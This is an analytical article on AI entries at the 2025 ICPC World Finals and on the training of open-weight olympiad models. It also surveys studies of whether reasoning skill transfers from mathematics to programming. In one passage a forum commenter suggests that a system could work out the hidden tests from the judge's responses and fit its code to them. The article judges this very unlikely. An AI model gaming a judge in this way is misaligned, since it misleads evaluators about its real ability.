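Mostafa Rohaninejad, who worked on OpenAI's entry, described it in an announcement that Willison (2025) quotes. GPT-5 and an experimental reasoning model both wrote programs, and the experimental model chose which ones to submit. GPT-5 wrote the accepted programs for eleven problems, and the judge accepted the first submission for each. The experimental model solved the hardest problem on the ninth submission.

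Ahmed El-Kishky, an OpenAI research lead who travelled to Baku, gave a slightly different account in a podcast interview. He said the experimental model had solved the last problem on its second attempt (Crouse, 2025, *How OpenAI Trained to Beat the World's Best Coders*). Both accounts could be right if GPT-5 wrote the first seven programs that the judge rejected.

Getting eleven programs accepted on the first try is a large improvement on o1-ioi, which had difficulty identifying its best programs. The experimental model had to pick out complete solutions before any feedback from the judge. El-Kishky confirmed that the models had no internet access but could compile and test their programs, which gave the experimental model some help in choosing.

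Rohaninejad wrote that the system used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever", meaning that it had no contest-specific code like the elaborate procedure behind o1-ioi. The entry was still an ensemble with a selection step, and El-Kishky said that both models made several attempts at each problem. OpenAI held a dry run a week before the finals.

The division of credit makes it hard to say what either model would have scored alone. GPT-5's eleven solutions equal the best human team's total, but another model selected them from GPT-5's attempts. The experimental model may have been able to solve many of the same problems. El-Kishky described it as more powerful than GPT-5 but slower, so GPT-5 may often have finished a correct program first.

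### Whether the IMO model took part

OpenAI said it had not trained any model specifically for the ICPC and that its ensemble consisted of general-purpose reasoning models. Rohaninejad's description of the ensemble does not identify the experimental model as the one that won gold at the IMO. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* comes closest to making that claim, reporting that "the same models" had already reached gold level at the IMO and the IOI. This is the outlet's paraphrase, and the article does not support it with a quotation from OpenAI.

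The paraphrase also can't be true of both models, because GPT-5, which supplied eleven of the twelve ICPC solutions, was not the IMO model. When Alex Wei announced the IMO result in July, he said the experimental model that achieved it was different from GPT-5, which OpenAI was about to release.

The experimental model OpenAI used at the ICPC could have been its IMO model. OpenAI had used the IMO model in an ensemble at the IOI a month earlier, and it described both the IMO and ICPC models as experimental and general-purpose. But that description would fit a newer checkpoint or a different model equally well. TechRepublic reports that Rohaninejad called the ICPC result a "great capstone" to the company's run in mathematics and programming contests, which connects the results but doesn't show that the weights were identical.

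The strict claim that one OpenAI model won gold in all three contests is therefore unsupported for the ICPC. Noam Brown's statement about an unmodified model covers only the IMO and the IOI. Even if OpenAI confirmed that the experimental model was the same one, we would know only that it solved one ICPC problem and selected programs for the other eleven.

### Google's ten solutions

Google's entry was an "advanced version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a reasoning system that explores several lines of thought in parallel. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that it started ten minutes after the human teams. It solved eight problems within 45 minutes and two more within three hours, for a combined time of 677 minutes.

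That would have put it second. The University of Tokyo, the faster of the two human teams that solved ten problems, had a total time of 1,116 minutes, according to the standings on CPHOF, a website that records programming contest results.

Lin and Cheng do not say whether the 677 minutes include penalties for rejected programs, or whether Gemini's time was counted from the human teams' start. Neither detail would change its rank. In a Codeforces discussion started by the user jonathanirvings, one commenter says Gemini made 17 submissions in total for ten problems, which would mean at most seven rejections on the problems it solved, or 140 penalty minutes. Adding those and ten minutes per problem for Gemini's late start would bring its total to 917 minutes, still about 200 fewer than Tokyo's.

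The number of problems solved is a better basis than time for comparing Gemini with the human teams, because each team could type only one program at a time while Gemini had several agents working at once.

### Problem C

Within the first half hour, Gemini solved Problem C, which none of the 139 university teams solved. The problem describes a network of ducts that carries liquid to a set of reservoirs. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, and a program must find the combination of settings that fills all the reservoirs as quickly as possible. There are infinitely many combinations, so the program can't try them all.

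A small example makes Gemini's method easier to follow. Suppose 12 litres a minute reach a junction with two ducts. One duct carries all its liquid to reservoir A, and the other leads to reservoir B but leaks half of what enters it. The reservoirs are the same size, and the aim is to make the slower one fill as fast as possible. The best division sends a third of the liquid towards A and the rest towards B, because each reservoir then receives 4 litres a minute and any other division would give one of them less.

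Balancing the reservoirs like this is difficult in a large network. Gemini instead gave each reservoir a priority value, which is the value of each litre that reaches it. Let a litre in A have value *p* and a litre in B have value 1 − *p*. The program can then look for the setting that delivers the most total value, without balancing the reservoirs. In the small case, sending everything towards A delivers a value of 12*p* a minute and sending everything towards B delivers 6(1 − *p*), so the program picks whichever is larger.

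For a bigger network, Gemini used dynamic programming, a technique that solves small parts of a problem, stores the answers and builds the full solution from them. A program can start at the junctions nearest the reservoirs and calculate the maximum value of a litre at each junction. It then works upstream to the source, using those values to choose the best ducts at each junction.

This solves the problem only for a given set of priorities. To get back to the original question, Gemini used the minimax theorem, a result that John von Neumann proved in 1928 while developing game theory. Lin and Cheng describe this step in words, but it can also be written as a formula. Let *r*ᵢ(*x*) be the rate at which reservoir *i* fills under setting *x*, and let the priorities *p*ᵢ be non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Then:

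max over *x* of [min over *i* of *r*ᵢ(*x*)] = min over *p* of [max over *x* of Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*x*)]

The left side is the original task of making the slowest reservoir fill as fast as possible. On the right, the program finds the most valuable setting for each set of priorities, then looks for the priorities that make that value as low as possible. The two sides are equal because the program can blend any two settings and get the corresponding blend of filling rates. In the small case, the larger of 12*p* and 6(1 − *p*) is lowest when *p* is 1/3, where both equal 4, the same answer as before.

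The program still has to find those priorities. A graph of the best value against *p* is shaped like a bowl, so a ternary search can find the bottom. This method tests two points that divide the range into thirds and discards the outer third beside the higher point. In the small case, the best value is 4 at *p* = 1/3 and 8 at *p* = 2/3, so the program discards everything above 2/3 and repeats the search on what remains. More reservoirs mean more priorities to set, so Gemini nested the searches. For every trial value of one priority, the program runs a full search over the next.

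Most of the difficulty here is mathematical. Once a programmer sees that the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the remaining steps use standard techniques. Problem C is a good example of how mathematical ability could help a model to program, but it doesn't show that Gemini learned the idea from mathematics. Strong competitive programmers also know ternary search and how to replace a hard constraint with a penalty, and Google had trained Gemini on problems written for them. The ICPC's judge also didn't require a proof that the theorem applied.

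### Gemini at the IMO and the ICPC

TechRepublic describes Gemini Deep Think's IMO result in July as the first officially certified gold-medal score by an AI system. Google called its entry in both the IMO and the ICPC an "advanced version" of Deep Think, so readers could think it entered the same model twice.

Lin and Cheng write that the ICPC result "builds directly on" the IMO result, but they don't claim that the same model achieved both. Their credits refer to "the advanced Gemini Deep Think for ICPC", which sounds like a separate version. The safest reading is that Google entered two versions from the same model family. These may have shared a base model, and perhaps much of their later training, but Google has not said how much their weights differed.

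Google also describes the training of the two versions differently. Its account of the IMO version mentions theorem-proving data. For the ICPC, Lin and Cheng write that reinforcement learning included "some of the most difficult problems coders have faced" and taught Gemini to learn from feedback on its results. Google could have covered both subjects in one training run or trained each version separately. Either way, Gemini practiced programming directly, so its ICPC score isn't evidence that skill at proofs transferred to programming.

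Google may also have prepared the two systems differently for their contests. It gave its IMO version earlier solutions and hints, according to its statement in *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. Lin and Cheng mention no similar material for the ICPC system, though they don't rule it out. Human contestants can study such material beforehand but can't bring it into the exam.

Gemini had worked without tools at the IMO, but at the ICPC several Gemini agents each proposed a solution, used a terminal to run programs and tests, and then revised their work in light of all the attempts. An agent could therefore use another's failed program to find the fault in its own, which would not be possible if the system only took many independent samples and picked the best.

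Google also had a separate project for competitive programming. Lin led its technical direction, and Google thanked six experts in the field for their insights in the announcement. By Brown's account, OpenAI's team instead discovered its IMO model's programming ability after the mathematics contest. Latent Space's *Captaining IMO Gold, Deep Think, On-Policy RL, Feeling the AGI in Singapore*, an interview with Google DeepMind's Yi Tay, presents the company's wider aim as scaling this kind of reasoning across every domain. A method that works in many domains would serve that aim even if each contest needed its own version of the model.

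Lin and Cheng add that in internal studies, a "similar version" of Gemini also reached gold level on the 2023 and 2024 World Finals, performing as well as the world's top 20 competitive programmers. These results suggest that the 2025 score was not due to a lucky set of problems. They are weaker evidence than the live result because the older problems were already public, and Lin and Cheng don't say whether Google had kept them out of the training data.

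### Test environments and what the ICPC confirmed

Both companies worked within the five-hour limit, but their setups differed. Google's system competed live in a remote online environment that followed ICPC rules, with guidance from the organisers. OpenAI entered an official AI track, received the same PDF of problems as the students, and submitted its programs directly to an ICPC judge. TechRepublic reports that OpenAI had the same test cases, memory limits and hardware as the student teams, though "hardware" presumably means the machines that ran the submitted programs, not the far larger ones that ran the models.

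| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 12 | 10 |
| Submissions | 20 | 17 |
| Models | GPT-5 and an unreleased experimental model | An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Training for programming | None specific to the ICPC; amount of general practice undisclosed | Reinforcement learning included very hard coding problems |
| Tools | Code sandbox, no internet access | Terminals for running code and tests |
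| Environment | AI test environment connected to the local judge | Remote online environment under ICPC rules |

Commenters on Codeforces noticed that the announcements were worded differently. One quoted a statement that OpenAI's team "was not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment" and used a special AI test environment, and suspected that OpenAI had sought an advantage over Google in resources and restrictions. The quote doesn't show which restrictions OpenAI avoided, so it can't confirm that suspicion, but it is a reason not to treat OpenAI's score of 12 and Google's score of 10 as a controlled comparison of their models.

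Google says the ICPC confirmed that Gemini's submitted solutions were complete and accepted, but that this review "does not extend to validating our system, processes, or underlying model". The confirmation therefore establishes that the programs solved the problems, but readers must rely on Google for which model wrote them, how much computation it used and whether anyone helped it.

OpenAI's result has much the same limits. An official judge tested its programs, and OpenAI published them in an online repository, where others can inspect and run them. But as at the IOI, readers can't use the programs to confirm OpenAI's account of which model solved which problem.

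### Doubts about the results

Some doubts raised on Codeforces had straightforward answers. One commenter wondered whether a system could submit thousands of programs, work out the hidden tests from the judge's responses and write code to fit them. Another replied that OpenAI had needed only one submission on eleven of the problems, and that the ICPC doesn't tell contestants which test a program failed. This kind of cheating is very unlikely with so few submissions and so little information from each.

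Another commenter found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had apparently solved Problem C, which no human team solved, before some easier problems. Someone replied with the suggestion that OpenAI had run a separate copy of the system on each problem at the same time, which would also explain why many submissions arrived close together. This is plausible, though OpenAI's description doesn't confirm it. Problems can also be hard for people and easy for AI, or the reverse, as El-Kishky observed after the contest.

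Two commenters doubted that the experimental model existed, and one complained that OpenAI had offered statements but no confirmation. Someone else pointed to the repository of solutions, but that doesn't answer the complaint.

One user in the discussion doubted that the public version of GPT-5 could solve Problem C, because the paid version had recently failed to solve the first problem of a Division 1 Codeforces contest after more than 40 minutes. This is a single anecdote, but the doubt is reasonable because subscribers would not necessarily get the test-time compute and answer selection that GPT-5 had at the ICPC. Participants also asked how many programs the systems had generated for each problem, but none of them knew.

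Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Guardian that claims of epochal importance for Google's result seemed overblown and that AI systems had been doing well on programming tasks for some time. But he thought the result might show progress towards AI-written code that people can rely on, because an ICPC program has to work correctly, at least on a finite set of tests.

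Lin and Cheng make a much broader claim, calling the contest results a significant step towards artificial general intelligence. They argue that understanding a complex problem, planning a solution and carrying it out flawlessly are also the skills needed to design drugs and microchips. This is partly right, since engineers do need to plan and check their work. But an ICPC problem comes with a complete specification and a judge that responds quickly. A drug designer may have to decide which problem is worth solving, then wait months for experimental results that are hard to interpret. The contest doesn't test those parts of the job, and Google's announcement includes no experiment showing that Gemini's programming skill carries over to them. El-Kishky was more restrained, describing competitions as a way to measure progress and not "an end goal in themselves".

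AI systems have since beaten every human contestant at other programming competitions, including the 2026 AtCoder finals and, in an unofficial run by Ficek and colleagues, the 2026 IOI. The 2026 ICPC World Finals have no AI results yet. The Dubai Media Office had announced the contest for 15–20 November 2026, but the ICPC now lists it for 4–9 April 2027.

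## Open-weight models with published training, general and specialised

OpenAI did not disclose how much it had trained its 2025 contest models in each subject, and Google described this only broadly. Several open-weight models have since reached gold level on the same problems, and their developers have published much more about the training. Some developers trained one model on every subject, while others trained a separate specialist for each. In both cases, the models were trained directly in the subjects where they reached gold.

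### DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was the first open-weight model to reach gold level on all three 2025 contests. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 35 out of 42 on the IMO problems and 492 out of 600 on the IOI tasks, and solved ten of the twelve ICPC problems. It would have placed tenth at the IOI and second at the ICPC.

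DeepSeek first trained specialist models by giving copies of one base model large-scale reinforcement learning, each in a single domain. The six main domains were mathematics, programming, logical reasoning and three kinds of work with software tools. Each specialist then wrote worked examples in its own domain, and DeepSeek trained a single model to imitate them all, a technique called distillation. This model was only slightly worse than each specialist, and a further round of reinforcement learning on all the domains together closed the gap.

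That process produced the standard model, DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek trained Speciale, an experimental variant, only on reasoning data and relaxed the penalty on long answers. It also added a dataset and a reward method from DeepSeekMath-V2, its earlier system for writing proofs. Speciale's rating on Codeforces problems was 2701, compared with 2386 for the standard model, but it wrote nearly twice as much text per problem. Speciale is therefore a general model only in a limited sense, since it covers several subjects but DeepSeek narrowed its training to the kind of work that contests reward.

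DeepSeek writes that Speciale reached gold at the IOI and ICPC "without targeted training". This probably means that DeepSeek did not prepare it for those two contests in particular, since programming was one of the six specialist domains in its training. The paper gives the number of tool-use tasks in the training data but not the number of mathematics or contest programming problems, so even this published account lacks some of the information needed to judge the claim.

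For each IOI task, Speciale wrote 500 programs without tools or internet access. DeepSeek discarded those that failed the sample tests or were too long, and used another of its models to remove answers containing an admission of failure. It then submitted the 50 remaining programs with the longest reasoning. OpenAI had used much the same rule for o3, but it had worked badly for gpt-oss-120b. Speciale's 492 points suggest that the rule can work well for some models, though DeepSeek did not report a score for random selection for comparison.

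At the ICPC, Speciale wrote only 32 programs per problem and needed at most three submissions for each problem it solved. Its first submission passed for Problem C, which no university team solved.

### How Nvidia trained Nemotron-Cascade 2

Nvidia later reached gold level on the same three contests with a much smaller model, Nemotron-Cascade 2. It has 30 billion weights and uses 3 billion of them for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for Speciale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also describes the model's training in enough detail to show when training introduced each subject.

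| Stage | Main training material | Contest subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supervised fine-tuning | Worked examples in many domains | Mathematics and programming |
| 2. Instruction following | Checkable requests, such as a limit of 200 words | Neither |
| 3. Multi-domain reinforcement learning | Science questions, tool use and structured answers | Neither |
| 4. Multi-domain distillation | Prompts from mathematics and earlier stages | Mathematics |
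| 5. Human preferences | Comparisons of whole responses | Neither |
| 6. Long documents | Questions about long texts | Neither |
| 7. Code reinforcement learning | 3,500 hard contest problems | Programming |
| 8. Software engineering | Faults in real software projects | Programming, but not contests |

Most of the training in both subjects came in the first stage. Nvidia used about 4.4 million worked examples from competition mathematics, and another 816,000 in which a model wrote or checked proofs. For contest programming, it used 4.2 million examples based on problems from sites such as Codeforces and AtCoder.

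Other models had generated these examples. DeepSeek's models produced most of the mathematics, with Speciale generating the proofs, and gpt-oss-120b produced the contest programming. Nemotron-Cascade 2 could therefore learn proofs from one model and programming from another, so it could have succeeded in both subjects without either skill developing from the other.

Mathematics had no reinforcement learning stage of its own. Training on it resumed in the fourth stage, partly to repair damage from earlier stages. Yang and colleagues had found that some kinds of reinforcement learning shortened the model's reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics. For the fourth stage they used three earlier or parallel versions of the model as teachers, each strong in a different area. The mathematics teacher was the version saved after supervised fine-tuning.

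In this stage, the model writes an answer and training compares its choice of each token with the teacher's. If *y* is the token the model wrote and *s* is everything before it, the training signal is:

log *P*(*y* | *s*) under the teacher − log *P*(*y* | *s*) under the model

Suppose the model gives the word "therefore" a probability of 0.2 at some point in a proof, and the teacher gives it 0.4. The training signal is log(0.4/0.2), about +0.69, which makes the word more likely there. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the signal is −0.69 and the word becomes less likely. This method gives feedback on every token, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives one score to the whole answer. In a trial on mathematics alone, the method raised the model's score on a 2025 American mathematics exam from 89.9% to 92.0% within 30 training steps, which restored the teacher's level.

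Programming did get its own reinforcement learning stage. Nvidia removed every problem that gpt-oss-120b had solved in all eight attempts, leaving 3,500 hard ones. The stage lasted 22 steps of 128 problems each, not quite one pass through the set. Supervised fine-tuning had covered far more, about 165,000 distinct programming problems.

Yang and colleagues ordered the stages to limit interference between domains, but domains can also help each other. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe the previous generation, which was trained on mathematics in a separate stage before programming and whose larger model reached silver level on the 2025 IOI tasks. They recall that in their earlier work, reinforcement learning on mathematics had "surprisingly" raised programming scores too. That is a sign of transfer, but measuring its size takes controlled comparisons of training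 domains, because the final scores of a model like Nemotron-Cascade 2 combine gains and losses from other domains with the effects of direct practice.

### Different procedures for proofs and programs

Nemotron-Cascade 2 used the same weights in all three contests, but Nvidia put them inside different scaffolds.

For the IMO, the model wrote proofs, judged them and revised them. It started with 128 proofs of each problem and checked each proof up to 64 times. The scaffold kept the 32 best and returned each to the model with eight of its checks, prioritising the most critical. The model then wrote four new versions of each, 128 in all, and the cycle could run for up to eight rounds. In the earlier tournament problem, for example, a first proof might omit the case in which Ana beat nobody. The model could find the gap when checking the proof, then fix it in the next version by putting her at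 the end of the line.

For the IOI, the scaffold relied on the official grader's verdicts. In each round, the model wrote 40 programs for a subtask. Its instructions included its earlier failed submissions with their scores, and successful programs for other subtasks of the same task. At the ICPC, it wrote up to 1,000 programs per problem, and Nvidia submitted them after some filtering.

The model solved the first five IMO problems for 35 points, the exact gold threshold. A 2015 IMO gold medallist, who was also one of the paper's authors, graded four of the five solutions, so the grading was less independent than official marking. Because the solution to Problem 2 relied on long coordinate calculations, Nvidia had a language model grade it using a reference solution and a marking scheme. Model judges sometimes accept flawed proofs, as happened with Nvidia's own entry at the 2026 IMO. With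 one point fewer, the model would have missed gold. Nvidia published the proofs, so mathematicians can check them.

The IOI result was almost as close. Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 439.28, just 0.98 points above the 438.30 required for gold. It got full marks on two tasks but only 39 and 28.75 on its weakest two. Yang and colleagues report that it could reach 507.66 with a budget of 5,000 programs instead of 2,000, so the narrow margin reflects the budget as well as the model's ability.

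It is also unclear whether Yang and colleagues stayed within the IOI's submission limit. They allowed 50 rounds per subtask, while the IOI allows 50 submissions per task. They write that their procedure follows the official rules, but they don't give the number of submissions for each task. That number could matter because the margin was less than a point.

At the ICPC, the model solved ten problems and missed B and G, the same two that Speciale missed. It needed more than 100 submissions each for Problems A and I, and at most 100 for each of the other eight. A human team with so many rejected programs would have had thousands of penalty minutes. The model would still have won gold with those penalties, because only three teams solved ten or more problems. Speciale's ten solutions are more impressive because it needed far fewer submissions.

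DeepSeek and Nvidia both ran these tests after the contests had ended and the problems were public, so their results are weaker evidence that the models can solve new problems than results from a live entry would be.

Yang and colleagues compared Nemotron-Cascade 2 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of similar size from another developer, and the results also help show how much three gold-level scores reveal about a model's other abilities. Qwen scored 348.6 on the IOI tasks, about 90 points lower than Nemotron-Cascade 2. But it fixed 69.2% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software projects, against 50.2% for Nemotron-Cascade 2. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which consists of practical jobs such as configuring a computer system, Qwen succeeded 40.5% of the time against 21.1%. Both of these tests involve a lot of programming, yet Qwen did better on them despite its lower IOI score.

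### Nvidia's specialists at the 2026 olympiads

Nvidia's gold-level systems of 2026 used separate specialist models from the Nemotron 3 Ultra family. The mathematics system scored 30 points, one above the IMO gold threshold. The programming system scored 535.4 on the IOI tasks, above the best human score of 498.27.

The mathematics specialists' extra training covered only proofs and related tasks. Moshkov and colleagues trained one specialist on 414,890 worked examples drawn from 15,818 problems. More than half of the examples taught it to judge proofs, and only about one in seven showed a first attempt at writing one. The other specialist was trained by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the general model could solve some of the time. Speciale was the judge used to select those problems.

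The emphasis on judging made the specialists stricter. When Moshkov and colleagues tested the models on 300 proofs, the general model accepted 31.6% of the incorrect ones, even though it had to approve a proof eight times out of eight. The specialist trained on worked examples accepted 4.5%. The two specialists together accepted only 1.1%, but also rejected most of the correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues preferred this strictness because accepting a bad proof would end the search for a better one, while a rejected proof could still return in a later round.

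The general model remained competitive as a problem solver. On 30 test problems worth 210 points, Moshkov and colleagues ran each model separately through eight rounds of writing, checking and revising proofs. In the first round, the accepted proofs earned 34 points for the general model, against 47 and 70 for the specialists. After eight rounds, the scores were 145, 152 and 147. The gap widened again when the system could also submit its best unaccepted proofs, with totals of 162, 180 and 165. Specialist training helped, but the general model already had much of the ability and used it when given more test-time compute.

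At the IMO itself, the system scored full marks on four problems and one point on each of the other two. It found all six of the proofs it submitted within the first 100 minutes of each session and did not improve on them in the remaining time. The run used about 4,800 GPU-hours.

Ficek and colleagues trained their IOI specialist on programming examples from GLM-5.2, a strong model from another developer, and used the 2025 tasks to decide how to run it. They also stored its weights at lower numerical precision, which reduced its single-attempt score on the 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8% but let it write 3.7 times as much in the same time. Nvidia accepted the lower score so that it could make many more attempts, with as many as 760 processors working at once.

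The organisers did not supervise the IOI run, so the score is unofficial, and readers must rely on Nvidia's statement that it observed the human contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. The system answered the tasks before their public release, so it could not have trained on them. Five later runs with a simpler procedure scored between 495.0 and 545.8. Even the lowest was 134 points above the gold line, so the gold-level result was not luck, although the system might not have beaten the best human in another run.

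Neither team reports testing its specialist on the other's contest. Comparing the proof specialists with the general model they started from on the IOI tasks would show whether training on proofs had changed their programming ability. Nvidia has released the proof specialists' weights, so someone outside the company could run this comparison.

### How a score of 130 became 468

The contest score of Ficek and colleagues' smaller specialist model can be broken down by cause. They started with Nemotron 3 Nano, a general model that averaged 130 points on the 2025 IOI tasks with one attempt per task. Supervised fine-tuning raised the average to 280, and reinforcement learning raised it to 291. Repeated attempts with feedback then brought the score to 468.

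Training therefore added 161 points, 150 from supervised fine-tuning and 11 from reinforcement learning. Test-time compute added 177, slightly more than half of the total gain. The first of the five rounds brought the average to about 361. The other four added the remaining 108 points, but in those rounds the model could see how the grader had scored earlier programs, so some of the final score depends on that feedback.

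This division depends partly on the order of the steps. Ficek and colleagues also measured a model's performance when it makes 200 independent attempts and keeps its best result on each subtask, ignoring the submission limit.

| Average IOI 2025 score | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before specialist training | 130 | 272 |
| After specialist training | 291 | 461 |

Training added 161 points with one attempt and 189 with 200 attempts. The extra attempts added 142 points before training and 170 afterwards. Each increased the gain from the other, and neither alone would have reached the gold line. The 468 is therefore not a measure of what the weights can do by themselves, nor should the scaffold get credit for everything above 291.

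The model gained the 150 points from supervised fine-tuning by learning to imitate 1.2 million examples of reasoning from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which itself averaged about 332 points with one attempt. When Ficek and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and began with reinforcement learning, 30 training steps added only about 19 points. Before fine-tuning, the model seldom solved a hard problem, so reinforcement learning had little to reward. Imitating a stronger model could teach it methods that it was unlikely to discover on its own.

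GenCluster, the tournament procedure that Samadi and colleagues used with gpt-oss-120b, had earlier reached gold without extra training of the model. When they replaced the tournament with majority voting, the score was only 314.22. Voting works when the right answer is the most common one, but on a hard IOI task wrong programs outnumber the few correct ones.

Ficek and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-Cascade 2 with one attempt per task, so the two models' scores can be compared with those of the specialised models. The table shows the percentages converted to points.

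| Model | One attempt | Full contest procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | 223 | 439 |
| gpt-oss-120b with GenCluster | 244 | 447 |
| Small programming specialist | 291 | 468 |
| Large programming specialist, before the 2026 changes | 304 | 502 |

None of the four was near gold with a single attempt. The procedures differ too much for an exact comparison, but each added 177 to 216 points. A general model with a good procedure could therefore match a specialist's medal. The large specialist also made better use of feedback than the small one, moving from 17 points behind after the first round to 34 ahead after the fifth. This difference in ability was not visible in their single-attempt scores, which were nearly equal.

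### One broad model or several specialists

Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 reached gold in mathematics and programming with one set of weights, while the company's 2026 systems did so with separate specialists. The medals alone do not show which approach was used.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 was trained on millions of examples in each subject, so direct training alone could explain both golds. Using a single set of weights for both therefore doesn't establish transfer between subjects.

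A second medal can easily look like transfer, as it does with SU-01, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made SU-01 by training a 30-billion-weight model to write rigorous proofs, partly by imitating Speciale. SU-01 scored 35 on the 2025 IMO problems once it could check and revise its work. It also passed the gold threshold on two years of International Physics Olympiad problems without that step.

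SU-01 started from a model that was already strong in physics, and its reinforcement learning included olympiad physics problems, so its skill in physics need not come from learning to write proofs. Li and colleagues argue that its reasoning carries over to other sciences, and SU-01 led models of similar size on a test of research-style questions. But its training examples also covered science more widely, so direct practice could also explain some of that result.

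## Experiments that train on one domain and test on another

The contest results can't show whether skill transferred between subjects or came from direct practice in each. Several groups have tested for transfer by training open-weight models on one subject alone and comparing their scores on other subjects before and after training.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics usually raised programming scores, but the size of the gain depended on the starting model, and some models got worse. These experiments measure only what the extra training adds to models already trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, and any explanation of the gains has to account for that earlier training.

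### From mathematics to programming

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model with 14 billion weights, on mathematics problems alone. They rewarded it for correct final answers. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from programming websites, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 42.6% to 57.7%.

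In *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) took stronger models that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 and trained them on about 49,000 mathematics problems and no programming problems. On another version of LiveCodeBench, a model with 7 billion weights improved from 37.6% to 44.4%, and one with 14 billion improved from 53.1% to 58.9%. Scores rose on every programming topic, and rose most on those that rely on mathematics, such as counting and combinatorics. Further training on programming then raised the smaller model's score by another 7.4 points, slightly more than the mathematics training had.

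*Magistral* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the French company Mistral, covers transfer between mathematics and programming in both directions. Training a 24-billion-weight model on mathematics raised its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, by 15.6 points, which is 78% of the 20-point gain from training on programming. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, training on programming gave 58% of the gain from training on mathematics.

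The newest of these studies, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), found less transfer. It reused Huan and colleagues' mathematics problems to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model. Qwen's LiveCodeBench score rose from 29.4% to 35.3%, but Gemma's barely changed, from 30.5% to 30.8%. On CodeContests, another set of contest problems, Qwen improved from 21.0% to 23.6% while Gemma fell from 24.4% to 21.0%. On a third programming test, DELTA, Gemma improved and Qwen did not. Gemma had also gained little in mathematics, so the training may simply have had less effect on it.

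Cheng, Huang and colleagues also trained a copy of Qwen on the same mathematics plus 5,000 programming problems. As expected, it did better on CodeContests, scoring 30.2%. It also scored 46.2% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.1% for the copy trained only on mathematics for the same number of steps. In this comparison, adding programming problems improved the mathematics score more than further training on mathematics did.

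### The transfer ratio

A transfer ratio is the relative gain in the new domain divided by the relative gain in the training domain. Suppose training on mathematics raises a model's mathematics score from 40% to 60% and its programming score from 30% to 36%. The relative gains are 50% and 20%, so the ratio is 0.4. A ratio of zero means no transfer. If the model improved in mathematics, a negative ratio means it got worse at programming.

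Huan and colleagues use a version of this called the Transferability Index. They first average the relative gains on all the tests in a group:

Δ*R* = average of (new score − old score) / old score

They then divide the result for the new domain by the result for mathematics and multiply by 100:

index = 100 × Δ*R*(new domain) / Δ*R*(mathematics)

Their model's scores on four mathematics tests rose by an average of 176%, and its LiveCodeBench score rose by 37%. Dividing the programming gain by the mathematics gain gives 0.21, or 21 on their scale. The table gives the same ratio for the other experiments, calculated with each study's own mathematics tests.

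| Starting model | Mathematics, relative gain | LiveCodeBench, before and after | LiveCodeBench, relative gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2025 experiment | 176% | 29.7 → 40.6 | 37% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base, 2026 experiment | 71% | 29.4 → 35.3 | 20% | 0.28 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 9% | 30.5 → 30.8 | 1% | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 31% | 37.6 → 44.4 | 18% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 24% | 53.1 → 58.9 | 11% | 0.46 |
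| Mistral's 24-billion-weight model | 94% | 22.7 → 38.3 | 69% | 0.73 |

These ratios are too fragile to rank the models. Relative gains are very large when the starting score is low. For example, Huan and colleagues' model went from 9.3% to 38.0% on the 2025 AIME, a relative gain of 309%, which makes its transfer to programming look small. By contrast, Gemma's ratio averaged over all three programming tests would be high, at 1.18, mainly because Gemma improved so little in mathematics.

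A single test can also dominate the index. Huan and colleagues report a value of 79.6 for reasoning tasks outside mathematics, although their published scores give about 84. Most of that value comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which their model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the index would be about 15. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues ran ACPBench on the same untrained base model, it scored 54.3%, so much of the earlier rise probably came from the method of testing. The base model may have been able to solve many of the problems but failed to give its answers in the required format.

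### Transfer among other subjects

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, data tables and simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it). Mathematics, programming and science scores rose readily after training in other domains, but logic, simulation and table scores rose much less unless the model had practised those tasks directly. The pattern was similar for models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

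In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from one domain at a time and found a similar imbalance. The table shows the change on each test in percentage points.

| Training domain | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
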